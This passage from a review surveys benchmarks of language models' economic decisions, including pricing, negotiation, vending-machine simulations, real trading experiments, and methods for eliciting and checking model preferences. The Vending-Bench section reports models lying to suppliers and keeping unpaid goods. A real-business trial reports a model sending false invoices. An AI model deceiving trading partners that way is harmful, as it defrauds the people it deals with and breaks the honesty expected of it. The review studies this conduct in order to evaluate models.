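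In the pricing task, the model sets prices for up to ten products and then receives the sales and profit for each. Demand shifts over time, either steadily or in a cycle. In Fish and colleagues' formula, sales and profit depend only on each price divided by a hidden number α, so the best price rises and falls in proportion to α. In the steady version, α can grow or shrink by up to half over the 100 periods. A model that found the best price at the start and never changed it could therefore end up charging as little as two-thirds of the best price or as much as twice the best price. The score is the profit from the last 50 periods divided by the largest possible profit, so the model has the first 50 periods to learn the pattern and must then keep anticipating it.

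### Scores of eight models

Fish and colleagues tested eight models released between May 2024 and November 2025, with twelve versions of each task at each difficulty level. The table gives average scores out of 100 at the hardest level.

| Model | Supplies | Scheduling | Pricing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.0 | 3.2 | 46.7 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 35.5 | 16.1 | 39.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 54.6 | 36.3 | 58.7 |
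| GPT-4.1 | 33.6 | 10.9 | 66.8 |
| o4-mini | 60.9 | 19.8 | 49.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 49.0 | 45.7 | 62.8 |
| GPT-5 | 75.6 | 90.5 | 58.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 99.6 | 86.1 | 71.9 |

Straight lines fitted to these results rise by 41 points a year for supplies, 50 for scheduling and 18 for pricing. Release date explains between a quarter and two-fifths of the variation across runs, so it only roughly predicts how any one model will score. The lines can't be extended far, because Gemini 3 Pro Preview found the best possible plan in eight of the twelve hard supplies runs and has 0.4 points left to gain. All eight models are old by the standards of late 2026. Testers would need larger versions of the tasks to tell current models apart, and the program can generate them.

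Models improved least at pricing. At the hardest level, GPT-5 scored about the same as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and even the best model missed 28% of the possible profit. Fish and colleagues suggest that a business with thin margins might need a score above 90 or 95 before handing such decisions to a model.

### What separated good runs from bad ones

Models that explored more did not consistently score higher. Fish and colleagues measured exploration in the supplies task as the share of a model's plans that were new. Newer reasoning models explored more, but across the supplies and scheduling tasks the correlation between exploration and score was statistically insignificant in four of six cases. Fish and colleagues also told Gemini 1.5 Pro that it had 100 attempts and that only the best would count. On the hard version, its exploration rate rose from 0.35 to 0.52, while its score fell from 35.5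 to 11.1. With twelve runs, the fall could be due to chance, but there is no sign that exploring more helped.

How well models used the feedback mattered more. In hard scheduling, some models kept submitting assignments with conflicts that the program had already reported, and how often they did so accounted for 86% of the variation in the eight models' scores. The content of their notes was also closely related to success. GPT-5, which scored 90.5, and GPT-4.1, which scored 10.9, each discussed the hidden preferences in about 74% of their paragraphs. But GPT-5 built longer rankings, such as "10, then 4, then 7", while GPT-4.1 mostly recorded one comparison or none.

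In the supplies task, the four reasoning models stayed within the budget more often than the other four and left less of it unspent. Both results depend mostly on arithmetic. Of the reasoning models, Gemini 3 Pro Preview tended to exchange many units of one product for many of another, while GPT-5 made small adjustments. In the pricing task, Gemini 3 Pro Preview wrote notes on the rate of drift and the position in the cycle, and its prices closely followed the moving optimum in ten of twelve basic runs. GPT-5 wrote more about small price experiments and adapted its prices much less well.

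These are correlations among eight models, and a generally stronger model may both write better notes and score higher. A tester could check whether the notes themselves help by giving a weak model a strong model's notes halfway through a run.

### Bargaining with a program

When two models negotiate, a poor result for one may be due to the other. *TERMS-Bench* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) therefore replaces the second model with a program that follows fixed rules. Before each negotiation, the program draws a hidden type: the worst price it will accept, how urgent the deal is, and whether its stance is conciliatory, neutral or aggressive. The tested model acts as buyer or seller and exchanges offers with the program for up to ten rounds. GPT-5.2 puts the program's offers into words but doesn't influence the prices. Every tested model faces the same 1,800 negotiations, so differences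 in their results can't come from the opponent.

The score is the share of the available gain that the model keeps. Suppose the buyer would pay up to $100 and the seller would accept $60. The available gain is $40, so a model that buys at $70 keeps $30 and scores 0.75. If the two sides don't agree, the model scores 0. In a third of the negotiations, the seller's minimum is above the buyer's maximum, and the model should not make a deal.

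| Player | Possible deals closed | Share of the gain kept |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 99.3% | 0.694 |
| GLM-5.1 | 95.1% | 0.686 |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.2% | 0.606 |
| Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro | 99.9% | 0.522 |
| GPT-4o mini | 52.2% | 0.189 |
| Rule: concede 30% of the remaining distance each time | 99.9% | 0.387 |
| Rule: concede 1% each time | 92.2% | 0.273 |

Many earlier tests reported how often models reach a deal, but that figure would have barely distinguished the models here, because twelve of the thirteen closed at least 95% of the possible deals. Doubao closed the most and kept about half of the gain. GPT-4o mini, the weakest, lost even to a rule that hardly concedes.

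Because Zhang and colleagues know the program's rules, they can also calculate a near-optimal strategy against it. The best models earned about 77% as much as this strategy. To explain the shortfall, the researchers repeated the negotiations with prompts that gave the model either the correct probabilities for the program's hidden type or the type itself. For Claude Opus 4.6, the probabilities recovered 18% of the shortfall, so that much was due to poor inference. Giving it the actual type recovered another 53%. The remaining 29% was due to poor bargaining, since it persisted when the model had all the relevant information. For GPT-4o mini, poor bargaining accounted for 98% of the shortfall, so better guesses about the program's type would hardly have helped.

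The middle share is harder to interpret. Zhang and colleagues conclude that decisions under uncertainty hold back the stronger models, but even a perfect negotiator would gain from learning the other side's limit. A model can therefore have a large middle share without having made a mistake, so the first and last shares are better evidence of a flaw in the model.

All thirteen models kept less of the gain when the tone of the program's messages reflected its hidden stance than when the tone gave nothing away, although the extra information should help them. The difference ranged from 0.009 to 0.063. Zhang and colleagues think that friendly messages lead models to concede too much. When they replaced the invented prices with ones based on Amazon price histories, the loss shrank for all eleven models they retested, by a median of 0.040. Models may rely less on tone when they have a market price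 to go by. The ranking barely changed, with a correlation of 0.90 between the two versions.

TERMS-Bench covers only negotiation over a single price with a programmed partner whose rules never change. A strategy that is optimal against this partner might do badly against a person who gets annoyed.

### A year with a vending machine

Andon Labs, a company that has AI agents run simulated and real businesses, tests models with *Vending-Bench 2*. The model starts with $500 and runs a simulated vending machine for a year. It has to find suppliers, negotiate by email, stock the machine, set prices and pay a $2 daily fee. Some suppliers try to cheat it, deliveries arrive late, and customers demand refunds. A run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages, and the score is the bank balance at the end.

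The balances below are from September 2026, except the last row, which is calculated from the rules. A model that did nothing would spend its $500 on fees in 250 days, and the simulation would end soon after it stopped paying.

| Model | Average final balance |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $10,937 |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 |
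| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $8,018 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | $5,422 |
| Grok 4.3 | $35 |
| Doing nothing | $0 |

Progress has been fast. In February 2026, Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits* reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had a balance of about $8,000, well ahead of Gemini 3 Pro. Seven months later, the best balance was almost twice that. Small gaps between models mean little because each average comes from five or six runs. Opus 5 is only $245 ahead of Opus 4.7, and Andon Labs gives a margin of $2,094 either way for Opus 5. More runs would be expensive, since each one with GPT-6 Astra costs $810.

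According to Andon Labs, the best models work at a steady rate all year and buy at good prices, though some get those prices dishonestly. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) counts a false statement as a lie only if the model had the true figure in front of it or evidently made the number up. By this standard, all three models lied to suppliers. Claude Opus 5.5 took the prices its last distributor had charged, multiplied them by about 0.79, and told a new supplier that the results were the distributor's prices. GPT-6 Sol also kept goods it had not paid for.

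The prompt makes the bank balance the only measure of success, so a model that refuses to lie may score lower. The balance therefore depends on which tactics a model will use as well as how capable it is. GPT-6 Astra came first without lying, so deceit isn't necessary for a high score, but a tester who sees only the balance can't tell whether a model lied to earn it.

### Real goods and real money

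Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) had models trade on behalf of 69 Anthropic employees, each with a budget of $100. In December 2025, Claude interviewed the employees about what they wanted to sell and buy, and agents then bargained for them without further human input. The agents agreed on 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees exchanged the goods, which included a snowboard and a bag of ping-pong balls.

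That was one of four parallel runs of the same market. In two of them, everyone had Claude Opus 4.5 as their agent. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 instead. This let Anthropic compare prices for the same item under different agents. A broken folding bike, with the same buyer and seller, sold for $38 when Haiku was the selling agent and $65 when Opus was. Across 161 items that sold at least twice, Opus got $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer. Each difference is about a fifth of the median price of $12.

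Participants hardly noticed the price gap between the models. On a scale where 4 is fair to both sides, they gave Opus's deals an average of 4.05 and Haiku's 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred the results of the Opus run. If all 28 had chosen at random, there would have been a 17% chance of at least 17 choosing Opus. User satisfaction would therefore have been a poor test of these agents. The participants were volunteers from one company trading with colleagues, so the size of the price gap may not carry over to other markets. Its direction is more reliable because the models were assigned at random.

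Results are much worse when models have to start a business from scratch. For Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, three models each launched five real online businesses. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) identifies the models as GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 Neon, and reports that each business had $1,000 in capital. All fifteen lost money, so a model that spent nothing would have done better. The average loss was $89 for OpenAI's model, $203 for Anthropic's and $256 for Google's. OpenAI's model lost the least even though it made no sales, while Anthropic's made eleven.

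Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) describes a similar test in which seven models each had $300 and 72 hours. None earned anything, and Qwen 3.8 sent strangers invoices for work it hadn't done. Three days is very little time to build a business, and neither test included people working under the same conditions, so the losses don't show that the models are worse at this than people.

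### With and without a known optimum

Fish and colleagues kept their tasks simple so they could calculate the optimum, and they contrast this with Vending-Bench, where nobody knows the highest possible balance. A model that scores 99.6 in the supplies task has almost nothing left to gain, but GPT-6 Astra's $15,515 in Vending-Bench could be close to the limit or a small fraction of it. Project Deal has the same limitation, since Anthropic can measure how much better Opus bargained than Haiku but not how much more money Opus could have made or saved.

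A known optimum also makes it easier to find the cause of a bad result. Zhang and colleagues could reveal the hidden type and rerun the negotiation. When a vending business does badly, the cause may be an expensive supplier, a bad price or a forgotten delivery, and someone has to read thousands of messages to find out which.

To get this precision, the designer has to decide in advance what can go wrong. A model can't cheat a supplier in the EconEvals supplies task, because there is no supplier to talk to. In Project Deal, an agent bought its user a snowboard identical to one he already owned, a mistake that the designer of a negotiation test would be unlikely to check for. Such behaviour may matter more to a business than a few points on an efficiency score.

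There is little evidence yet on whether the two kinds of test rank models alike. Three of the ten leading models on the Vending-Bench 2 leaderboard also took TERMS-Bench. Both tests ranked Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 above GPT-5.5, but Opus 4.6 beat Opus 4.7 on TERMS-Bench and trailed it on Vending-Bench 2. On Vending-Bench 2, Opus 4.7's lead is large enough to separate it from the other two models, but Opus 4.6's lead over GPT-5.5 is too small to separate them.

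A realistic test can still have useful baselines. The result of doing nothing is easy to calculate, and in the real-money test it would have changed the headline from a win for OpenAI's model to a loss for every model. For the vending machine, a tester could write a short program that buys from one honest supplier, adds a fixed markup and restocks every week. If a model can't beat that program, even a balance of thousands of dollars is weak evidence of business skill.

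## Eliciting a model's preferences

In most of the tests so far, the prompt told the model what to maximise, but everyday requests often leave that open. A user who asks an assistant to book a good hotel room hasn't said how much extra they would pay for a harbour view, so the model has to decide. Testers study such trade-offs by collecting many of the model's choices and working out which ranking, interest rate or price best explains them. Even random answers have a best explanation, so each method also needs a measure of how well the explanation fits.

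### Choices between pairs

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked 23 models to choose between pairs of outcomes drawn from a set of 500, which ranged from receiving a kayak to an asteroid devastating the Earth. Each prompt asked which of two states of the world the model would prefer and allowed only "A" or "B" as a reply. The team usually asked each question ten times at temperature 1, and showed each pair in both orders. Because 500 outcomes form 124,750 pairs, a program chose which pairs to test, starting with a random selection and then concentrating on the closest pairs and the least-compared outcomes.

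They then fitted a random-utility model, which treats the utility of an outcome as a number that varies from one reply to the next. Outcome *x* has an average utility μ(*x*) and a variance σ²(*x*), and the probability of choosing *x* over *y* is

Φ((μ(*x*) − μ(*y*))/√(σ²(*x*) + σ²(*y*))),

where Φ(*z*) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below *z*. If the average utilities differ by 1 and both variances are 1, this is Φ(1/√2), so the model should choose the better outcome 76% of the time. A gap of 2 raises the rate to 92%. If the gap is 1 but both variances are 4, the rate falls to 64%.

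The formula's predictions can fail. Suppose all variances are 1, and a language model picks A over B 76% of the time and B over C 76% of the time. The utility gaps add up to 2, so it should pick A over C 92% of the time. If it usually picks C instead, no set of utilities can reproduce its choices.

Mazeika and colleagues tested the fitted utilities by using them to predict which outcome the model would usually pick in pairs left out of the fitting. Random guessing would be right half the time. Accuracy rose with model size. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) repeated the procedure with seven newer models, including GPT-5.4 mini and DeepSeek V3.2. Each model ranked policies, and ranked whose lives to save by country, by religion and by species. Accuracy averaged 94.4% over the 28 rankings and was never below 88.9%.

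Mazeika and colleagues tested transitivity by drawing random sets of three outcomes and estimating how often a model's choices between them formed a cycle. Three pairwise choices can come out in eight ways, two of which are cycles, so random choices would form a cycle 25% of the time. The largest models' choices did so less than 1% of the time.

Models that scored higher on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, were more decisive, and the utility they assigned to a gamble was closer to the average utility of its possible outcomes. On open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that value systems emerge in language models as they grow.

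The results are good evidence that a single ranking explains most of a capable model's answers to this prompt, but weaker evidence about where the ranking comes from. A model could also produce few cycles and an excellent fit by always giving the answer it predicted most people would give. Some of the improvement with model size may come from better reading comprehension, since a model has to understand both outcomes to rank them consistently.

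### Indifference and refusal

A prompt that allows only "A" or "B" has no answer for indifference. Mazeika and colleagues found that when GPT-4o chose between $3,000 and a car, it picked option A whichever was listed first. In both orders, it took the money when the sum was raised to $10,000 and the car when the sum was lowered to $1,000. They interpret "always pick A" as the model's way of expressing indifference. Averaging the two orders turns such answers into a 50% choice rate, and this made the utilities fit much better for a wide range of models.

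Averaging over the two orders is sensible, but the evidence doesn't show that the model is indifferent. The same pattern would appear if GPT-4o slightly preferred the car but also slightly favored whichever option came first. It would pick A in both orders when the effect of position outweighed the preference, and would choose the same item in both orders once the sum was high or low enough.

A more direct check is to let the model say that it has no preference. *Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) asked 24 models to compare 16 values, such as truthfulness and privacy, and allowed the answers "equal preference" and "depends". The models gave these answers in 48% to 100% of comparisons. A forced choice would have turned all of them into votes for one value or the other.

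Answering "depends" is also different from being indifferent. A model may strongly value both privacy and truthfulness but decline to rank them without knowing the situation. A forced choice can turn either conditional preference or indifference into a 50% choice rate, so the fitted utilities can't distinguish the two.

Dropping neutral answers and refusals can make a model's preference look stronger than it is. In a hypothetical test of 100 questions, a model answers "depends" to 84, favours privacy in 12 and favours truthfulness in 4. A tester who drops the neutral answers would report that the model favours privacy 75% of the time, although it did so in only 12% of its replies. The share of neutral answers should therefore be reported with the result.

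### Lists of delayed payments

Researchers can quantify a model's preference by having it choose across a range of prices or delays. In the EconEvals patience test, Fish and colleagues have the model choose, on a user's behalf, between $100 now and a larger sum after one month, six months, one year or five years. For the one-year delay, the larger sum runs from $101 to $120 in steps of $1. The model answers each question twenty times, with the order of the options reversed half the time.

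If $*X* after *T* years is exactly as good as $100 now, the implied annual interest rate under continuous compounding is ln(*X*/100)/*T*. A model that turns down $104 after a year but accepts $105 therefore has an implied rate between ln(1.04) and ln(1.05), or about 3.9% to 4.9%. The list has no smaller steps, so the range can't be narrowed further. If the delay were one month instead of a year, the same choices would put the upper end of the range at about 59%.

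One of the test's three scores is the preference score, which Fish and colleagues call the litmus score. It is the interest rate that best matches all the model's choices. Another, the reliability score, is 1 minus the average difference between the model's choices and those of a player who follows that rate exactly. Suppose a model never waits for $104 or less, waits half the time for $105, and always waits for $106 or more. It differs from that player by 0.5 at one of the twenty sums, so the average difference is 0.025 and its reliability is 0.975. A player who tossed a coin for each choice would differ by 0.5 at every sum, so the chance score is 0.5, not 0.

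The competency score is the model's accuracy on a version of the questions in which the prompt states the user's interest rate, so each question has a right answer. At 5%, the break-even sum after a year is $105.13, so the model should turn down $104 and $105 but accept $106 and $107.

Fish and colleagues use the same three scores for the choice between efficiency and equality. Over 30 rounds, the model assigns tasks to four workers, the best of whom earns the company 19 times as much per unit of work as the worst. Pay depends only on the size of a worker's tasks, and equalising pay costs about 30% of the highest possible revenue. Fish and colleagues prompt the model to raise revenue and reduce differences in pay, without specifying how to weigh the two goals. A preference score of 1 means full efficiency and 0 means full equality. They again measure competency in runs with a single goal.

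Reliability here is 1 minus the standard deviation of the preference score over 18 runs. It also has a high floor of about 0.5, because scores between 0 and 1 can hardly have a standard deviation above 0.5. Even scores spread evenly over the whole range would have a standard deviation of 0.29, and so a reliability of 0.71.

| Model | Implied interest rate | Reliability (patience) | Efficiency (1) or equality (0) | Reliability (efficiency or equality) |
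|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 11.4% | 0.80 | 0.16 | 0.91 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 6.9% | 0.87 | 0.06 | 0.92 |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 7.5% | 0.88 | 0.19 | 0.65 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 5.5% | 0.82 | 0.17 | 0.67 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 6.8% | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 5.3% | 0.95 | 0.01 | 0.98 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 7.4% | 0.75 | 0.33 | 0.74 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 4.9% | 0.90 | 0.03 | 0.95 |
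| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.4% | 0.95 | 0.23 | 0.82 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 11.3% | 0.84 | 0.69 | 0.89 |
| GPT-4o | 6.7% | 0.87 | 0.07 | 0.88 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.1% | 0.94 | 0.00 | 0.99 |
| o4-mini | 3.9% | 0.94 | 0.07 | 0.94 |
| GPT-5 mini | 3.8% | 0.95 | 0.21 | 0.84 |
| GPT-5 | 4.9% | 0.98 | 0.23 | 0.77 |
| Grok 3 Beta | 5.9% | 0.88 | 0.03 | 0.96 |

Every model except Gemini 1.5 Pro had competency scores of at least 0.92 on both tests. Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 0.71 on efficiency and equality, and Fish and colleagues didn't test its competency on patience. A simple greedy rule also scores above 0.90 on efficiency and equality, so high competency on that test shows only that a model can follow either goal.

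Three competent models combined the two goals inconsistently from run to run. Claude 4.1 Opus scored 0.97 for competency but only 0.65 for reliability, which is worse than an even spread. It scored either below 0.4 or above 0.8 in each run, so its average of 0.19 combines two quite different policies. Claude 4.5 Haiku and GPT-5 also tended towards extremes. A company that tried one of these models only once could easily misjudge how it would treat the staff next time.

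The equality scores may reflect a broader tendency. When a developer's models favoured equality, American survey respondents also saw that developer's models as leaning further towards the Democratic party. The comparison covers only four developers, so it could easily be a coincidence.

The implied interest rate also reflects more than a preference for having money sooner. Gemini 3 Pro Preview's rate was 24.8% for one month but 9.0% for five years. Its stated reasons for turning down $105 in a month were that the payer might default and that $5 wasn't worth the trouble of keeping track of the debt. A fixed cost of waiting can produce this pattern without any impatience about the near future. If a user has a true rate of 5% and values the trouble of waiting at $1, the one-month choices imply a rate of 17% and the five-year choices 5.2%.

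Mazeika and colleagues offer another explanation. They had GPT-4o choose between $1,000 now and sums delayed by up to 60 months, and found that its choices closely followed a hyperbolic curve, in which the implied rate falls as the delay grows. A tester could separate the two explanations by multiplying all the sums by 100, which would make a fixed cost of $1 almost irrelevant but leave a hyperbolic curve unchanged.

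### Budgets and willingness to pay

Economists have an older test of coherence that uses purchases. Suppose a shopper has $12 to spend on each of two days. On Monday apples cost $2 and loaves $1, and she buys five apples and two loaves. On Tuesday the prices are swapped, and she buys two apples and five loaves. On each day she could have bought the other day's basket for only $9, so she seemed to prefer Monday's basket on Monday and Tuesday's basket on Tuesday.

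The generalized axiom of revealed preference rules out such contradictions, including those that involve a chain of baskets. If a set of purchases satisfies the axiom, some utility function in which more is always better can explain all of them. Yiting Chen and colleagues applied this test to ChatGPT in 2023. ChatGPT's budget choices were more coherent than people's in several domains, according to *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* by Reusens, Goethals and colleagues (2026).

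That result comes from a long-outdated model, and the test is also easy to pass. A shopper who always spends half her money on apples and half on loaves never violates the axiom, regardless of prices or what she likes to eat. The test checks for contradictions and can't show that a model considered the options. A tester should at least report how often random spending would pass on the same budgets.

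Reusens and colleagues estimated how much particular features are worth to a model. They listed all 480 combinations of seven hotel-room features, including price, and paired them at random into 240 choices. The prompt described the model as an assistant that makes all of a user's decisions, and allowed only "A" or "B" as an answer. They fitted a logit model to the answers. It has the same form as the Bradley–Terry formula behind the GameBench ratings, with the utilities of the two rooms in place of the players' ratings. Each utility is a weighted sum of the room's features, plus a constant that captures any bias towards one position. Willingness to pay for a feature is its weight divided by the weight of a one-dollar price cut. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the weights of club access and price were 9.94 and −13.25 per standard deviation. The standard deviations were 0.5 and HK$566 respectively, so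 club access was worth (9.94/0.5)/(13.25/566), or about HK$849.

The table gives the estimates in Hong Kong dollars, next to those from a 2015 study of people choosing among the same features.

| Feature | Llama 3.3 70B | GPT-4o | Gemini 3.1 Pro | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harbour view instead of city view | 511 | 116 | 264 | 771 |
| One floor higher | 8 | 11 | 11 | 22 |
| Club access | 1,874 | 1,349 | 849 | 437 |
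| Wine and beer in the free minibar | 325 | 304 | 165 | 226 |
| Smartphone for guests | 1,287 | 377 | 128 | 164 |
| Free cancellation | 1,616 | 712 | 439 | 122 |

All three models valued the club and free cancellation much more than people did, and the view much less. The exact amounts are less certain. No two rooms in the test differed in price by more than HK$1,600, so no single choice could have shown directly that Llama would pay HK$1,874 for the club. When Reusens and colleagues swapped the order of the two rooms in every question, the estimated value of the view fell from HK$511 to HK$193 for Llama and rose from HK$116 to HK$365 for GPT-4o.

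The method divides the weight of each feature by the weight of price, so it breaks down when price hardly affects the choice. When the prompt described a business traveller whose company paid for everything, the estimated value of club access to Gemini rose to HK$92,562 a night. When the prompt also included three examples of expensive past choices, Gemini seemed to prefer higher prices, and every estimate became meaningless. The method also fails when price decides every choice. For a student on a tight budget, Gemini always took the cheaper room, so its choices didn't show what any feature was worth.

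Reusens and colleagues also tried four smaller models but excluded them. These models tended to pick the first room regardless of its features, or their choices seemed to favor high prices. A willingness-to-pay estimate therefore needs at least two checks before anyone interprets it. Raising a room's price should make the model less likely to choose it, and swapping the order of the rooms should leave the estimate roughly the same.

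### Stated and revealed preferences

None of these tests shows whether a model's answers predict what it does elsewhere. *Alignment Revisited* compares a model's general principles with its decisions in particular scenarios. It starts from 23 questions about morality, risk, fairness, reciprocity and other matters. One is whether it is acceptable to sacrifice one life to save five. In the matching scenarios, the model controls a car that can swerve away from five pedestrians and hit somebody else. GPT-4.1 accepted the principle. It swerved when the car would hit one other person, but not when it would hit two.

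The main measure is the absolute deviation, which is the difference between the probability that a model endorses a principle and the probability that it follows it. The researchers estimate the first from ten paraphrases of the general question and the second from the scenarios. A model that endorses a principle 90% of the time and follows it 50% of the time has a deviation of 0.4. The average was 0.371 for GPT-4.1 and 0.355 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. The abstract mentions four models, but the results cover only these two. The researchers left out Claude 3.7 Sonnet because it gave neutral answers to about 84% of the general questions.

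A deviation of 0.37 is large, but it should be compared with the deviation expected by chance, not with zero. If a model chose at random in both settings, with ten answers in each, the average deviation would be about 0.18. Some of the scenarios also change more than the setting. A model can accept one death to save five people but reject two deaths to save five without being inconsistent, because the trade-off is different.

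Other inconsistencies are harder to justify. GPT-4.1 answered that people put physical attractiveness before financial success when they choose partners. Playing Peter, it chose the more attractive of two women over the one with the higher income. Playing Kate, it chose the richer of two men whose looks and salaries matched the women's. Its explanation of Kate's choice cited compatibility and left out that only the sex of the characters had changed.

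The paper's second measure, Kullback–Leibler divergence, is less trustworthy. It compares the same two sets of probabilities but gives more weight to choices that were unlikely according to the general answers. On one question GPT-4.1's absolute deviation was 1, meaning it went from always favouring a principle to never following it. The divergence should then be infinite, but the table lists 2.514. For Gemini, one question has a deviation of 0.312 and a divergence of zero, which is impossible because the divergence is zero only when the probabilities are equal. The claim that GPT-4.1 is much more sensitive to context than Gemini depends on this measure, since their average absolute deviations are almost the same.

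The size of the gap also depends on whether models may decline to choose. Mahajan and colleagues compared each model's ranking of the 16 values with a ranking inferred from its decisions in 3,000 dilemmas. When they forced Llama 3.1 405B to choose in both the general questions and the dilemmas, the two rankings had a correlation of about 0.2, which could easily arise by chance with 16 items. When they let it answer "equal" or "depends" to the general questions and excluded those answers, the correlation rose to about 0.7. Part of the apparent gap seems to come from forcing models to rank values they had no firm ranking for.

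Allowing neutral answers in the dilemmas too lowered the correlation to around zero or below for many models. Many models chose "depends" or "equal" so often that too few decisions remained to rank 16 values, so the low correlation doesn't show that their stated values were false.

Zhou and Ackerman ran a stricter test of whether a model's preferences affect the quality of its work. Seven models wrote essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations. The researchers promised each model that if its piece won a competition, a sponsor would fund a specific outcome from either the top or the bottom third of the model's own ranking. Judges who couldn't see the promise preferred the work done for the high-ranked outcome in 51.2% of decided comparisons, with a 95% interval of 48.7% to 53.6%.

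When the prompt instead urged the models to make an effort, the judges preferred the result 76.8% of the time, so the models did have room to improve. The sponsor's promise also affected their work, since work for a harmful cause won only 40.5% of comparisons with work for no stated cause. The rankings were coherent and predicted further answers of the same kind very well, but they didn't predict effort. Testers therefore have to measure effort directly to find out whether a model will work harder for some clients than others.

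### Coherence under one prompt

A model can rank options coherently under each of two prompts and still have no stable preferences. For example, it might rank A above B above C when writing a news article, and C above B above A when writing a video script. Neither set of choices contains a cycle, and a utility function fits each exactly. Tests for cycles and utility fit can't detect the reversal because they only compare choices made under the same prompt.

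An experiment by Mazeika and colleagues shows how much of a model's preference ranking can come from the prompt. They had models play American politicians and elicited preferences in the usual way. The utilities of models playing Bernie Sanders and Donald Trump had a correlation of only 0.13. A change was the right response, because each prompt named a different person.

They also translated the questions and changed the phrasing, option labels and punctuation. The utilities of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini stayed highly correlated across these changes. This suggests that the two models' preferences are fairly robust to surface changes, but because the 500 outcomes were very different, the correlation could be high even if many similar outcomes switched order.

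Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, had five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, compare 50 outcomes either with no context or while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. The categories of outcomes stayed in broadly the same order, but rankings within categories changed considerably. Exchange rates between outcomes, such as how many lives in one region count as much as one life in another, shifted by a median factor of 2.47.

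Small changes in a model's choices can cause such large shifts. Mazeika and colleagues calculate exchange rates by fitting the utility of *N* lives as *a* ln(*N*) + *b*, and report that GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. When two groups have the same *a*, the exchange rate is exp(*d*/*a*), where *d* is the difference between their *b* values. If *a* is 0.5, increasing *d* by only 0.45 multiplies the exchange rate by 2.47. With unit variances, that increase would move a choice rate from 50% to 62%. A ranking can therefore be fairly stable even when the exchange rates are not, so a figure such as "ten lives for one" should be reported with an uncertainty interval and checked with a second prompt.

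Changing the form of the question can have a similar effect. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) tests whether one set of dollar values could reproduce the numerical judgments that six models gave about flights, apartments and hotels. The judgments were persistently inconsistent, especially across different types of question. The willingness to pay inferred from a model's choices between hotel rooms may therefore differ from the price it gives when asked directly.

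## Designing a test of sensitivity to wording

A test of wording sensitivity can give misleading results if the new wording changes the decision the model is asked to make. It can also mislead because a model that samples its replies will sometimes choose differently even when the prompt is identical.

### Changes to a prompt, from least to most meaning

Suppose a company asks a model to choose between two suppliers. North charges $90 an order and delivers 85% of orders on time, while South charges $100 and delivers 95% on time. The table lists eight ways to change the prompt, roughly in order of how much each could change its meaning.

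| Change | Example | What a chooser could learn from it |
|---|---|---|
| Formatting and option labels | A table instead of sentences, or "1" and "2" instead of "A" and "B" | Nothing |
| Option order | South before North | Very little, though people may list a favourite first |
| Paraphrase | "Which supplier would you pick?" instead of "Choose a supplier" | Very little, if the emphasis is the same |
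| Irrelevant details | "Both firms have blue vans" | Little, unless the chooser assumes the writer had a reason to mention it |
| Gain or loss framing | "15% late" instead of "85% on time" | Perhaps what the writer considers normal |
| Language | The same prompt in French | Where the user probably lives |
| Social setting | "My boss will see your answer" | Who cares about the choice |
| Stated goal | "Keep costs as low as possible" | What to maximise |

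Changing the format, labels, order or phrasing, or adding truly irrelevant details, tests invariance because a sensible chooser would have no reason to choose differently. A stated goal does provide a reason, and a model that ignores it has failed to follow the instruction. Every test should include a change that gives a reason to choose differently, such as raising South's price to $1,000. Otherwise a model that picks South whatever the numbers would look perfectly stable.

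Language and social setting can also supply relevant information, so a test should report their effects separately from sensitivity to wording. Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations*, similarly distinguish changes to how a prompt presents a fixed set-up from changes to the set-up itself. To study social pressure, *Measuring Pragmatic Influence in Large Language Model Instructions* (2026) puts the added context in a separate opening and leaves the task instruction unchanged, so any effect must come from the opening.

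### Checking that two prompts are equivalent

Some changes to a prompt can be strictly checked to confirm that they preserve its information. *Foundations of Stochastic Lexical Calculus* (2026) defines two presentations as carrying the same information if a fixed procedure can turn each into the other without knowing anything more about the facts. A short program can do this for changes such as turning a table of suppliers into bullet points, reversing the order of the suppliers, or replacing 85% with 0.85. Free paraphrases aren't guaranteed to meet this definition, so people have to compare them with the original.

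The safest paraphrases change very little. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026), a study of risky choices, varied only the opening words: "You will be provided with", "Here are" or "Please consider". Larger rewrites can shift the emphasis. *When Stability Fails* (2026) compared two similar requests to rank genes and notes that slightly different instructions may explain part of the difference in results.

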